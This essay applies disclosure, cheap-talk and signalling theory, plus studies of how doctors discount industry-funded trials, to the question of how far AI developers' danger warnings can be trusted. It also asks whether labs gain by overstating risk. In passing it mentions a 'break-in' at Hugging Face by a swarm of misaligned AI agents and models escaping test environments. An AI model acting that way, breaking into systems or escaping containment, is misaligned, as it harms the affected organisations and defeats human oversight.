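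The inference also depends on knowing what the sender wants. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) found that a decision maker can rely on a single interested party if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated, knows which variables matter and knows the party's preferences. Decision makers often don't know a frontier developer's preferences. Assuming the worst about a missing result is straightforward when the developer wants to look safe. But if the developer might want to look formidable, the result it would most like to hide could be one showing that its model is harmless.

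### Silence with an excuse

Milgrom assumed that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and left open the case where the buyer cannot. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye modeled that case in 1985, with investors who cannot tell a manager who has no information from one who is hiding it. Full disclosure then fails, because a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

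In the example of the safety test, let p be the chance that the developer has a score at all. Silent developers are now a mixture. Those with no score would average 50 if tested, and the others are concealing poor scores. A developer publishes when its score beats the average that readers attribute to this mixture. On the scale from 0 to 100, the cut-off is

100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If readers think it 50% likely that a developer has a score, the developer can hide any score below 41. At 90%, the cut-off is 24. Even at 99%, developers still hide scores below 9. This also hurts developers that never ran the test, because at 50% readers treat them as if they had scored 41 instead of 50.

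A developer may also withhold a result for good security reasons, for instance because the report explains how to exploit unpatched software. Readers cannot distinguish this from ordinary concealment, so p becomes the chance that the developer is free to publish.

Dye's excuse was unrelated to what the evidence showed, but security reasons mostly arise when a model can do something dangerous. Suppose security reasons prevent publication half the time when the safety score is below 50 and never when it is above. Silence then suggests a dangerous model even when the developer did not choose to be silent, and the cut-off drops from 41 to 21. So a developer that says it cannot publish for security reasons has given readers some information, if they believe the reason.

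Anthropic had a security reason to withhold details of flaws that Mythos found, but what readers infer from the omission will depend on how they see its motives. Those who agree with Sam Altman that the announcement was marketing will suspect that the unpublished flaws are less serious than the published ones, while those who think developers play down danger will suspect that they are more serious. Readers can't apply Milgrom's rule until they settle whether Anthropic wanted to exaggerate the danger or play it down.

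A developer that withholds a report until a flaw is repaired can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the report in the meantime. The fingerprint reveals none of the contents, but once the report is released, anyone can use it to confirm that the developer had written the report by the date the fingerprint was published and has not changed it since. Outsiders still cannot tell whether there were other reports.

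### Advisers who pull in opposite directions

A regulator who cannot get the truth from one interested source can ask a second. In 2001, the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a cheap-talk model in which two fully informed experts speak in turn. They showed that consulting the second expert always helps if the two want to push the decision in opposite directions, but never helps if they want to push it in the same direction.

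A rule like theirs shows why. In an example on the same scale of severity and strictness, a safety campaigner wants strictness 0.1 above the severity and a developer wants it 0.1 below. Both know the severity, and the campaigner speaks first. The regulator follows the campaigner unless the developer names a figure so low that the developer would gain nothing from it if the campaigner had told the truth.

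Suppose the severity is 0.5 and the campaigner reports it honestly. The developer would like the regulator to believe 0.4 and would gain from any figure between 0.3 and 0.5, so the regulator disregards the developer's figures in that range. If the campaigner says 0.6 instead, the regulator will accept a correction to 0.4 or below, because a developer facing a danger of 0.6 would not gain from one. The developer then says 0.4 and is believed, which leaves the campaigner, who hoped for 0.6, worse off than if they had told the truth.

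The rule fails near the bottom of the scale. If the severity is 0.05 and the campaigner says 0.15, a convincing correction would have to be below zero. Krishna and Morgan found that, for this kind of reason, one round of advice never reveals everything, but a longer debate with rebuttals can.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between sources of verifiable evidence is not generally enough for a decision maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less prior knowledge and strategic skill, because each side has a reason to produce what the other leaves out.

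These results assume that both experts know the truth, an assumption that often fails for AI. After the July break-in, critics such as John Schulman could question OpenAI but could not contradict its answers, because they did not have its logs. Hugging Face could contradict OpenAI, but only about what the agents did on Hugging Face's own systems.

Experts with access may also read the same logs differently, so disagreement no longer proves that one of them is lying. Lu (2017) studied cheap talk from several experts whose observations contain such noise. Full revelation then cannot be achieved, and each expert again conveys only a range. Consulting experts with small, opposite biases is still a good policy.

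Adding more sources can even reduce what a reader learns. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, a sender who expects others to disclose has less reason to do so. If a careful evaluation takes months of staff time and exposes a laboratory to lawsuits, each of five laboratories may leave the job to the others, and a regulator can learn less from five than from one. When concealing evidence is costly instead, the effect reverses, and a sender who expects others to disclose has more reason to do the same.

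Governments also have to decide whom to ask. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Park and Squintani (2024) analyse a leader's choice between two advisers. One shares the leader's views but has information that is imprecise or overlaps with the leader's own. The other is more biased but knows more. A ministry faces much the same choice between its own technical staff and a developer's. Its staff share its goals, but much of what they know about the newest models may come from the developer.

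### An adviser who speaks against type

A biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, even when nobody argues the other side. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker may do best to seek advice slanted towards the option they already favour, because advice matters only if it can change the decision.

Suppose an official thinks it 10% likely that a new model is dangerous and will block its release only if that estimate passes 50%. A neutral but fallible adviser would object to release 70% of the time if the model is dangerous and 30% of the time if it is safe. An objection would raise the official's estimate to only 21%, so the release would go ahead whatever this adviser said. An adviser known to favour release would object 30% of the time if the model is dangerous and 2% of the time if it is safe. An objection from this adviser would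 raise the estimate to 63%, and the official would block the release. The biased adviser would miss most dangers but would sometimes prevent the release of a dangerous model, which the neutral adviser never would.

*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied this reasoning to foreign policy, where leaders have particular reason to want warning of mistakes because others will hold them accountable. In the American debate, David Sacks, a critic of AI pessimism, would be a biased adviser of this kind. If he urged the President to delay a model, his advice would carry more weight than the same advice from a safety campaigner. His support for releasing a model is little evidence that it is safe.

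A warning from an adviser known for optimism can be weighed like a report against interest, but this depends on the adviser not exploiting that reputation. Kydd (2003) points out in *Which Side Are You On?* that Calvert's advisers have no preferences of their own and make recommendations with given probabilities, so their honesty is never in question. A real adviser could use a reputation for optimism to serve his own interests, as a technology investor would if he warned only about models made by companies he had not invested in.

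### Mediators and the trouble with wanting peace

The mediator in Kydd's model has preferences. A state is deciding how much to concede to an adversary that may be willing to fight. The mediator has imperfect information about the adversary's resolve and tells the state what that information indicates. If the mediator says the adversary will fight, the state concedes more and war becomes less likely.

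A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will warn the state that its adversary is willing to fight, whatever the information suggests, so the state has no reason to believe the warning. A mediator who partly shares the state's dislike of concessions would say so if the adversary seemed to be bluffing, so its warnings are credible. But a mediator who disliked concessions even more than the state did might conceal a real threat.

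Kydd compares two warnings that an opponent would fight. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent word to Argentina's president, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The message was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Slobodan Milosevic. The Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, but notes the counterargument that Russia no longer sided with Milosevic by then and that the invasion threat was unimportant. Two cases can illustrate Kydd's model but hardly test it. Kydd also cites a study by Patrick Regan in which neutral interventions were associated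 with longer conflicts than biased ones.

Mediators can be credible for reasons other than partiality. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic mediators risk more than others by deceiving, because their news media are more likely to find out.

For AI, Kydd's model suggests that an organisation founded to bring about a slowdown will have trouble convincing Beijing that the danger justifies one, because it would say so whether or not it were true. Beijing would more readily believe a Chinese scientist who wants China to lead the field, and Washington would more readily believe someone who wants America to win. The model fits imperfectly because Kydd's mediator reports on an adversary's resolve, while the scientist would report on a danger to both countries.

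The scientist also needs independent information, as Kydd's mediator has. An outsider may not be able to get it, since developers can refuse access, as Anthropic did when a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos. Relaying the parties' own claims would not help, because a state with a reason to bluff its adversary has the same reason to bluff a mediator the adversary trusts. An international panel that only compiled developers' test results would have the same problem.

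A partisan is also the wrong choice for some tasks. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, considers a mediator who must persuade two parties to trust each other. In a single round of dealings, a mediator who is biased towards either side or wants only cooperation is ineffective. A credible mediator cares about the issue, holds a moderate position on it and does not find conflict too harmful. Beijing might therefore believe a Chinese scientist about what a model can do, but still want assurance from someone else that American laboratories would honour a limit on it.

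### Signals that cost something

A sender who has no checkable evidence can still support a claim by doing something that would not be worth doing if the claim were false. Economists call this costly signalling and associate it with Michael Spence, who studied education as a way for able workers to show employers their ability. Kydd gives the example of a state that mobilises its army in a crisis, which raises the risk of war and so demonstrates a willingness to fight.

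A costly action is evidence for a sender's claim only if it would cost more were the claim false. Suppose a developer says its new model is too dangerous to release and gives up $200 million in revenue by keeping it off the market. If the model is dangerous, releasing it would also have cost the developer $150 million in expected damages, so the net cost of withholding it is only $50 million. If the model is safe, the net cost is the full $200 million. If being believed is worth $100 million in investment and prestige, withholding pays only when the model is dangerous, so readers can trust the signal. If being believed is worth $250 million, withholding pays in both cases and readers learn nothing from it.

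Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos to a small group of corporate customers looks like a signal of this kind, but outsiders do not know how much it cost the company. If Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve the public, or could charge more for exclusive access, the restriction cost it little and is weak evidence of danger. A later section examines whether warnings have cost developers anything in practice.

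Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information without signals like these, much of it through ordinary talk. But even talk may have consequences for a speaker who can be caught lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this as a middle case between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. Senders exaggerate until the consequences of going further would be too great, and receivers who understand this mark the claims down. Those receivers can work out the truth except at the top of the scale, where different senders make the same claim.

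A company preparing to list its shares, as OpenAI was in July, faces this kind of cost. Investors can sue over a false statement of fact in a prospectus much more easily than over a chief executive's remark in an interview. A specific claim, such as the number of times a model has escaped its test environment, is therefore more credible in a prospectus than in an interview. A warning that the company's models "may behave in unexpected ways" is hardly better evidence in a prospectus than elsewhere, because it would also be true of a harmless model.

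## Do people discount interested sources by the right amount?

Doctors who read drug trials are in much the same position as people who read a developer's account of its own AI model, because the company that sells the drug often pays for the trial and decides what to publish. Researchers have measured how much doctors discount such trials and how biased the trials are, so we can compare the two.

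### How doctors read company-funded trials

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues invited 503 American internists to judge trials of three invented drugs, and 269 took part. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* quotes their methods. Each doctor read three abstracts, describing a rigorous trial, a middling one and a weak one. One abstract named no funder, one named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and one named a large drug company in which the lead author had a financial stake. Funders and levels of rigour were randomly paired, and every trial reported that the drug worked.

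The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones, and they also trusted trials less when a company funded them. Compared with an abstract that named no funder, one that named a company had 29% lower odds of a doctor being confident in the results and 32% lower odds of a doctor being willing to prescribe the drug. If half the doctors would have prescribed the drug with no funder named, about 40% would have done so with a company named. The gap between company and NIH funding was wider, with the odds roughly twice as high for NIH funding.

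The doctors rated company trials as less rigorous "regardless of the actual study design", so they discounted even trials with good methods. Kesselheim and colleagues thought good methods should protect a trial from this discount, because a sponsor has less room to influence a blinded, randomised trial. They worried that too much suspicion could do harm, and cited a large, well-designed trial that many of a journal's readers thought did not justify a change in treatment, partly because industry had paid for it. But applying the same discount to every company trial is not clearly a mistake. A 10% chance of dishonesty almost halves a likelihood ratio of 9, but cuts a ratio of 1.5 only to 1.4. Better methods should make readers less suspicious, but any remaining suspicion weakens strong evidence more than weak evidence, and the two effects may roughly cancel.

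### Was the doctors' discount warranted?

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

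The standard checks for bias did not explain the difference, since sponsored studies did as well as others on most of them and better on blinding. This weakens the case for judging a trial by its visible methods alone. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which published Kesselheim's study, lists ways to bias a trial that still looks rigorous, such as comparing the drug with a weak alternative or replacing the main outcome with one that came out better.

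A rough calculation converts Cochrane's figure into a discount. Suppose half of all tested drugs work, and an independent trial favours the drug 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Independent trials then favour the drug half the time, and company trials, at 1.27 times that rate, favour it 63.5% of the time. If the whole excess comes from trials that would have favoured the drug whether or not it worked, 27% of company trials are of that kind. The likelihood ratio of a favourable result then falls from 4 to about 2, so the odds that the drug works should be about half what they would be after a favourable independent trial. That is close to the discount the doctors applied to company trials relative to NIH trials, although willingness to prescribe a drug is not the same as belief that it works.

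The same excess could arise without bias. If companies tested only promising drugs, of which 72.5% worked, honest company trials would also favour the drug 63.5% of the time, and readers would have no reason to discount them. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* concludes that some discount is rational if hidden problems are more common in industry-funded work, but that the right size is unclear. Cochrane's reviewers did attribute the excess to bias, so the doctors' discount looks reasonable, or at least not badly wrong.

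For the best-known clinical trials, the discount for industry funding may even be too small. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded entirely by industry (92%), and in 80% of those with mixed funding. If only half of the treatments in the first group were really better, a favourable result would be at most 1.2 times as likely for a better treatment as for one that wasn't. The share of treatments that were really better may well be higher than half, since doctors tend to cite successes.

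### Readers who say they are suspicious

Two European experiments found no clear discount. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used 75 real abstracts of industry-funded trials with favourable conclusions. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one abstract, with the funder and the authors' financial ties either shown or removed. Showing both lowered the doctors' confidence by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

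Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic. Those who saw that a drug company had paid for the trial rated its credibility 4.64 out of 10, and those who saw no such notice rated it 4.76. Afterwards, the psychiatrists agreed strongly (8.0 out of 10) that a drug company can influence results, but those who agreed most rated the company-funded trial no lower than the others did.

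These findings conflict with Kesselheim's less than they seem to. His odds ratio for confidence converts to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, and neither European study was large enough to rule that out. The French study was designed to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. The doctors may also have paid different amounts of attention to funding. Kesselheim's participants saw three funders side by side and, according to NEJM, knew that the study was about funding disclosures, although their invitation had mentioned only prescribing decisions. The French and Dutch doctors read a single abstract and did not know what the researchers were testing. People may discount interested sources mainly when something reminds them to. News coverage of an AI developer's warning often reminds them by quoting a rival or critic on the company's motives.

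### Do readers notice reports against interest?

Half of the Dutch psychiatrists read that the new drug worked no better than an established one and had important side effects. When the manufacturer had paid for the trial, this result went against its interest, so a careful reader would have found it especially credible. The psychiatrists rated unfavorable results 0.81 points more credible than favorable ones, but the gap was the same whether or not a company had paid. They seem to have distrusted favorable results in general without considering who gained from them.

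People can take a speaker's motives into account when those motives are plain. In 1978 the social psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had participants read a speech that favoured environmental protection over business. Participants first read about the speaker's background or audience, which led them to expect either that position or the opposite one. The speech was more persuasive when participants had expected the opposite position, and they also thought the speaker less biased.

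Eagly and colleagues distinguished speakers with a "reporting bias", who know the truth but won't say it, from those with a "knowledge bias", whose background leads them to sincerely believe something false. A warning that drives away a frontier developer's customers is good evidence against reporting bias. It does little to rule out knowledge bias, because staff who spend their days with other believers in powerful AI could sincerely overrate their models even when doing so hurts the company.

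### When advisers admit a conflict

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people discounted biased advice too little even when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. In the experiment, one participant advised another on what a jar of coins was worth. The second was paid for guessing accurately, while some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Disclosure also made the advice worse. Advisers who had disclosed their interest felt freer to exaggerate, and had a strategic reason to do so, since they expected the other person to discount their advice.

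Later work supports the view that disclosure does little for the person receiving advice. In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated a follow-up experiment from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Like the original, the replication found little or no sign that people discounted advice more when they knew of the adviser's conflict of interest. Some experiments are more encouraging, but Cain and Banker argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that those experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, as in AI, an adviser's bias is usually harder to see. The Incidental Economist even mentions studies in which patients trusted doctors more after hearing of their conflicts.

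Disclosure laws sometimes change what advisers do. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research finding that doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer of several kinds of drug after a disclosure law. It also cites research finding that the 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments from drug companies but concentrated the payments among fewer doctors.

### Proposals from an adversary

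The discount is much larger when the source is a rival state. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross, with colleagues, asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% of respondents thought it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev (Ross, 1995, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*). Ross called this reactive devaluation, the tendency to rate a proposal lower because an adversary put it forward.

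If we treat the analysts as the neutral source, Gorbachev's name cut the odds of approval by four-fifths, while a drug company's name cut the odds of a doctor's confidence by less than a third. The gap is wide, although the questions were too different for an exact comparison.

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies run during an ongoing conflict. In the first, Israeli Jews liked an Israeli-written peace plan less when they thought it came from the Palestinians than when they thought it came from their own government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed the other side had written it. Jewish hawks, but not doves, also thought that a proposal from Israel's own dovish government was bad for their people and good for the adversary. The third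 study examined whether the name on a plan changes what readers take its terms to mean. If it does, two governments could disagree about what a sentence on "loss of control" claims, even before they disagree about whether it is true.

Reactive devaluation is not necessarily a mistake. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), another study of Israeli attitudes, points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is evidence about its value. Gorbachev was unlikely to offer a plan that hurt the Soviet Union, and Americans who believed that one side's gain was the other's loss had reason to be wary. These experiments show that people discount opponents' proposals, but not that they discount them too much, because none measured how wary people should have been.

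There is less reason to discount a rival state's findings than its proposals. If China favours a treaty, that is some evidence that the treaty suits China. If a Chinese laboratory reports that a model can disable a power grid, the danger may threaten both countries, and China's willingness to report it is not evidence against that. Some discount would still be rational, because a government can gain by frightening a rival into slowing down. But a reader who discounts test results as heavily as treaty proposals is probably discounting them too much.

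### How far the public trusts AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports how nationally representative samples of American adults rated AI scientists, scientists in general and climate scientists. In February 2025, 1,716 people rated the first two groups, and in November 2023, 1,538 people rated climate scientists. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is better.

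| | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Unbiased in their own field | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all items | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Americans thought AI scientists were nearly as competent as other scientists but clearly less trustworthy. Political ideology explained only 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists, so partisans do not yet discount warnings about AI the way they discount warnings about the climate.

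People who distrust AI scientists may still believe their warnings. AI scientists scored worst on unintended consequences, and someone who expects AI research to go wrong will readily believe a researcher who agrees. Walter and colleagues did not separate company scientists from academics, which probably matters because earlier research cited in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* found that people think better of publicly funded scientists than of privately funded ones.

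Polls from autumn 2026 found widespread alarm about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports similar worry across both parties and little confidence in either to manage the technology. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) interprets a Politico poll as showing that most Americans believe AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. But respondents could have agreed with those warnings without being persuaded by the people who gave them, because they could have formed the same fear from films or from the summer's incidents.

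*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used American survey data from 2023 and found that people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support regulation, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to support it. People can therefore distrust developers and still support the rules that some developers say are needed.

### Changing the messenger and nothing else

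Most experiments on AI warnings vary the message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested themes on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children moved them most and existential risk least. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants found catastrophic risk plausible only after hearing about a real case of harm, the Hugging Face break-in. That would fit the view that people need less trust to accept an event they can check than a forecast. But the script for that round also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and either change could have made the risk seem more plausible. The project also sought ways to build support for regulation, so it is itself an interested source.

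*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a text by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that avoided existential risk. Each author's text was different, so a difference in the experts' reactions could be due to the author or the text.

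*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the experiment closest to this question. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risk from one of six sources, including AI companies, scientists and governments. They rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between two sources of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, twice the size of the discount that Kesselheim's doctors applied. None of the sources was a rival government.

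None of these studies isolates how much the source of an AI risk warning reduces the weight people give it in the countries that would have to agree on limits. An experiment could do this by giving people there a test report and varying the named source: a developer's chief executive, an academic, an independent evaluator, the reader's own government, a rival government or no one. Half the people would read a version that warns of danger and half a version that reassures, to separate suspicion of hype from suspicion of a cover-up. Detecting a discount of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people for each combination of source and version, or 4,800 per country.

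Participants would state the probability of danger before and after reading a report. If an academic's report moved them from 10% to 40% and a developer's moved them from 10% to 20%, their implied likelihood ratios would be 6 and 2.25. To test whether that discount was the right size, the researchers would need claims that outsiders had already confirmed or refuted, such as reports of software flaws. They would then compare the participants' ratios with how often each kind of source had been right.

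## Do AI developers gain by overstating the danger of their products?

Critics who think developers exaggerate the danger of AI disagree about what the companies gain from it. Some say a frightening product looks powerful to customers. Others say that fear leads to rules that shut out rivals, that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, or that danger attracts investors. People often make these charges together, but each implies something different about how a developer will behave, and some fit the record better than others.

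### The four charges and who makes them

Critics who call AI companies' warnings advertising argue that describing a product as dangerous implies that it is powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a technology able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." Lee Vinsel, who coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021, was complaining mainly about journalists and academics who "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes." Critics now apply the term to companies that both promote their own products and warn of catastrophe from them.

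Critics who allege regulatory capture say AI developers spread fear to get regulation that serves them. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in October 2023 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry." The same month, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that large companies that would rather not compete with open-source models were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction."

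Critics who call the warnings a distraction care more about present harm. The Spanish AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras said, "There is marketing, there is distraction and there is an attempt to shirk responsibility," at a briefing described in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026). The philosopher Shannon Vallor objected in 2024 that talk of "superhuman" AI reduces people to machines for completing tasks, and so hides damage already under way. The technology critic Paris Marx has argued that fantasies of superintelligence draw attention away from what the companies do now, such as building enormous data centres.

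A charge similar to the advertising one is that developers overstate danger to impress investors. López de Mántaras said that presenting models as autonomous and very powerful exaggerates the technology's reach to investors as well as customers. The blogger Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department "called 'existential risk.'"

| Charge | What developers should do if it is right | What would count against it |
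|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Stress danger in what they show customers | They sell on convenience, and alarm puts buyers off |
| Capture | Back binding rules that weigh more on smaller rivals | They fight such rules, or ask that small firms be exempt |
| Distraction | Keep quiet about present harms | They raise present harms too, and the public worries about both |
| Investor | Stress danger most when raising money | They tone it down for investors, or investors complain about it |

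The critics have interests as well. When LeCun accused rival developers, his employer was giving away its models' weights, and he now runs an AI company of his own. Ng invests in AI start-ups, and Sacks is a technology investor. A reader who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its commercial motives should discount these accusations too.

### Why an industry might want to be regulated

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler set out the standard account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Governments can keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes and fix prices in ways that firms cannot manage themselves. In return, firms offer politicians votes and money. The firms usually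 win because each has a lot at stake and they are few enough to organise, while millions of consumers each lose too little to fight back.

Stigler tested this on American limits on truck weights in the 1930s. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier loads, and so did states where railways carried goods over long distances and faced less competition from trucks. He also noted that the board regulating American airlines had not approved a new trunk carrier since it was created in 1938.

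In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle added sincere believers to Stigler's theory, which doesn't need them, with his account of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it removed their competition. The Baptists' sincerity made the law respectable, and the bootleggers profited from it. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI and cast the chief executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers. Under Yandle's account, though, an executive could be both, sincerely worried about AI and in a position to profit from regulation.

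The size of the benefit depends on how legislators write the rules. If compliance costs every developer $50 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half its revenue on it, while Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, would spend less than a tenth of one per cent. Such a rule would protect Anthropic from competition by start-ups. Exempting firms with revenue below $500 million would remove that protection against the start-up, although a firm that had just passed the threshold would still pay a tenth of its revenue.

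Exemptions do not protect other large developers. Economists have understood since the early 1980s that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. If a new law requires a test that Anthropic already runs, the burden falls on OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Karpf (2026) makes this version of the capture charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, saying that Anthropic has called only for regulation that gives it a comparative advantage.

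### September 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

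That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that the July break-in at Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits among developers in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Trent recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX agreed with him within hours.

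Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was "not worried enough to delay going public." The offering went ahead on 19 November. It raised a record $81.34 billion, at a price above the range Anthropic had marketed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026).

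The timing of Amodei's essays is weak evidence that Anthropic used fear to sell shares, even though it looks suspicious. He published long essays on AI risk or policy in January, June, September and November 2026. If four essays fall at random over a year, there is a 57% chance that at least one lands in the ten weeks before a share offering. Even if a company using fear to sell shares were certain to publish one then, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.7. The offering's success is also weak evidence, because Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was up by about 1,200%, which is reason enough to want the shares.

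Karpf's point about delay is better, because it concerns a sacrifice that Amodei could have made and did not. It shows that his fear has limits or that he thinks a rich Anthropic makes the world safer, but not that he exaggerated.

### Were they worried before they had anything to sell?

The fullest reply to the critics, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), came out in October. It calls all these stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be very stupid.

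His evidence about the leaders' past is hard to explain away. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a debate about how to reduce the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity, and a 62-page transcript of it survives. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to OpenAI's executives. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

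In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity."

So Amodei, at least, did not invent his fear to sell shares. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reached the same view of Anthropic's leaders after years of weighing corporate claims, and wrote that they "aren't faking it". But Amodei's early alarm also makes his warnings less informative. Someone who was already alarmed in 2013, when AI could do very little, might be alarmed in 2026 whatever the evidence showed. He would then be like the tester in the earlier example who reports danger every time, although he would sincerely believe his own warnings.

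Amodei's best defence against this charge is that his message has changed. He writes that calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He now asks for a slowdown in response to two developments that others can examine, so this request deserves more weight than his general statement that AI is dangerous.

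### Researchers with nothing to sell

Alexander's argument about outside experts rests mainly on a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

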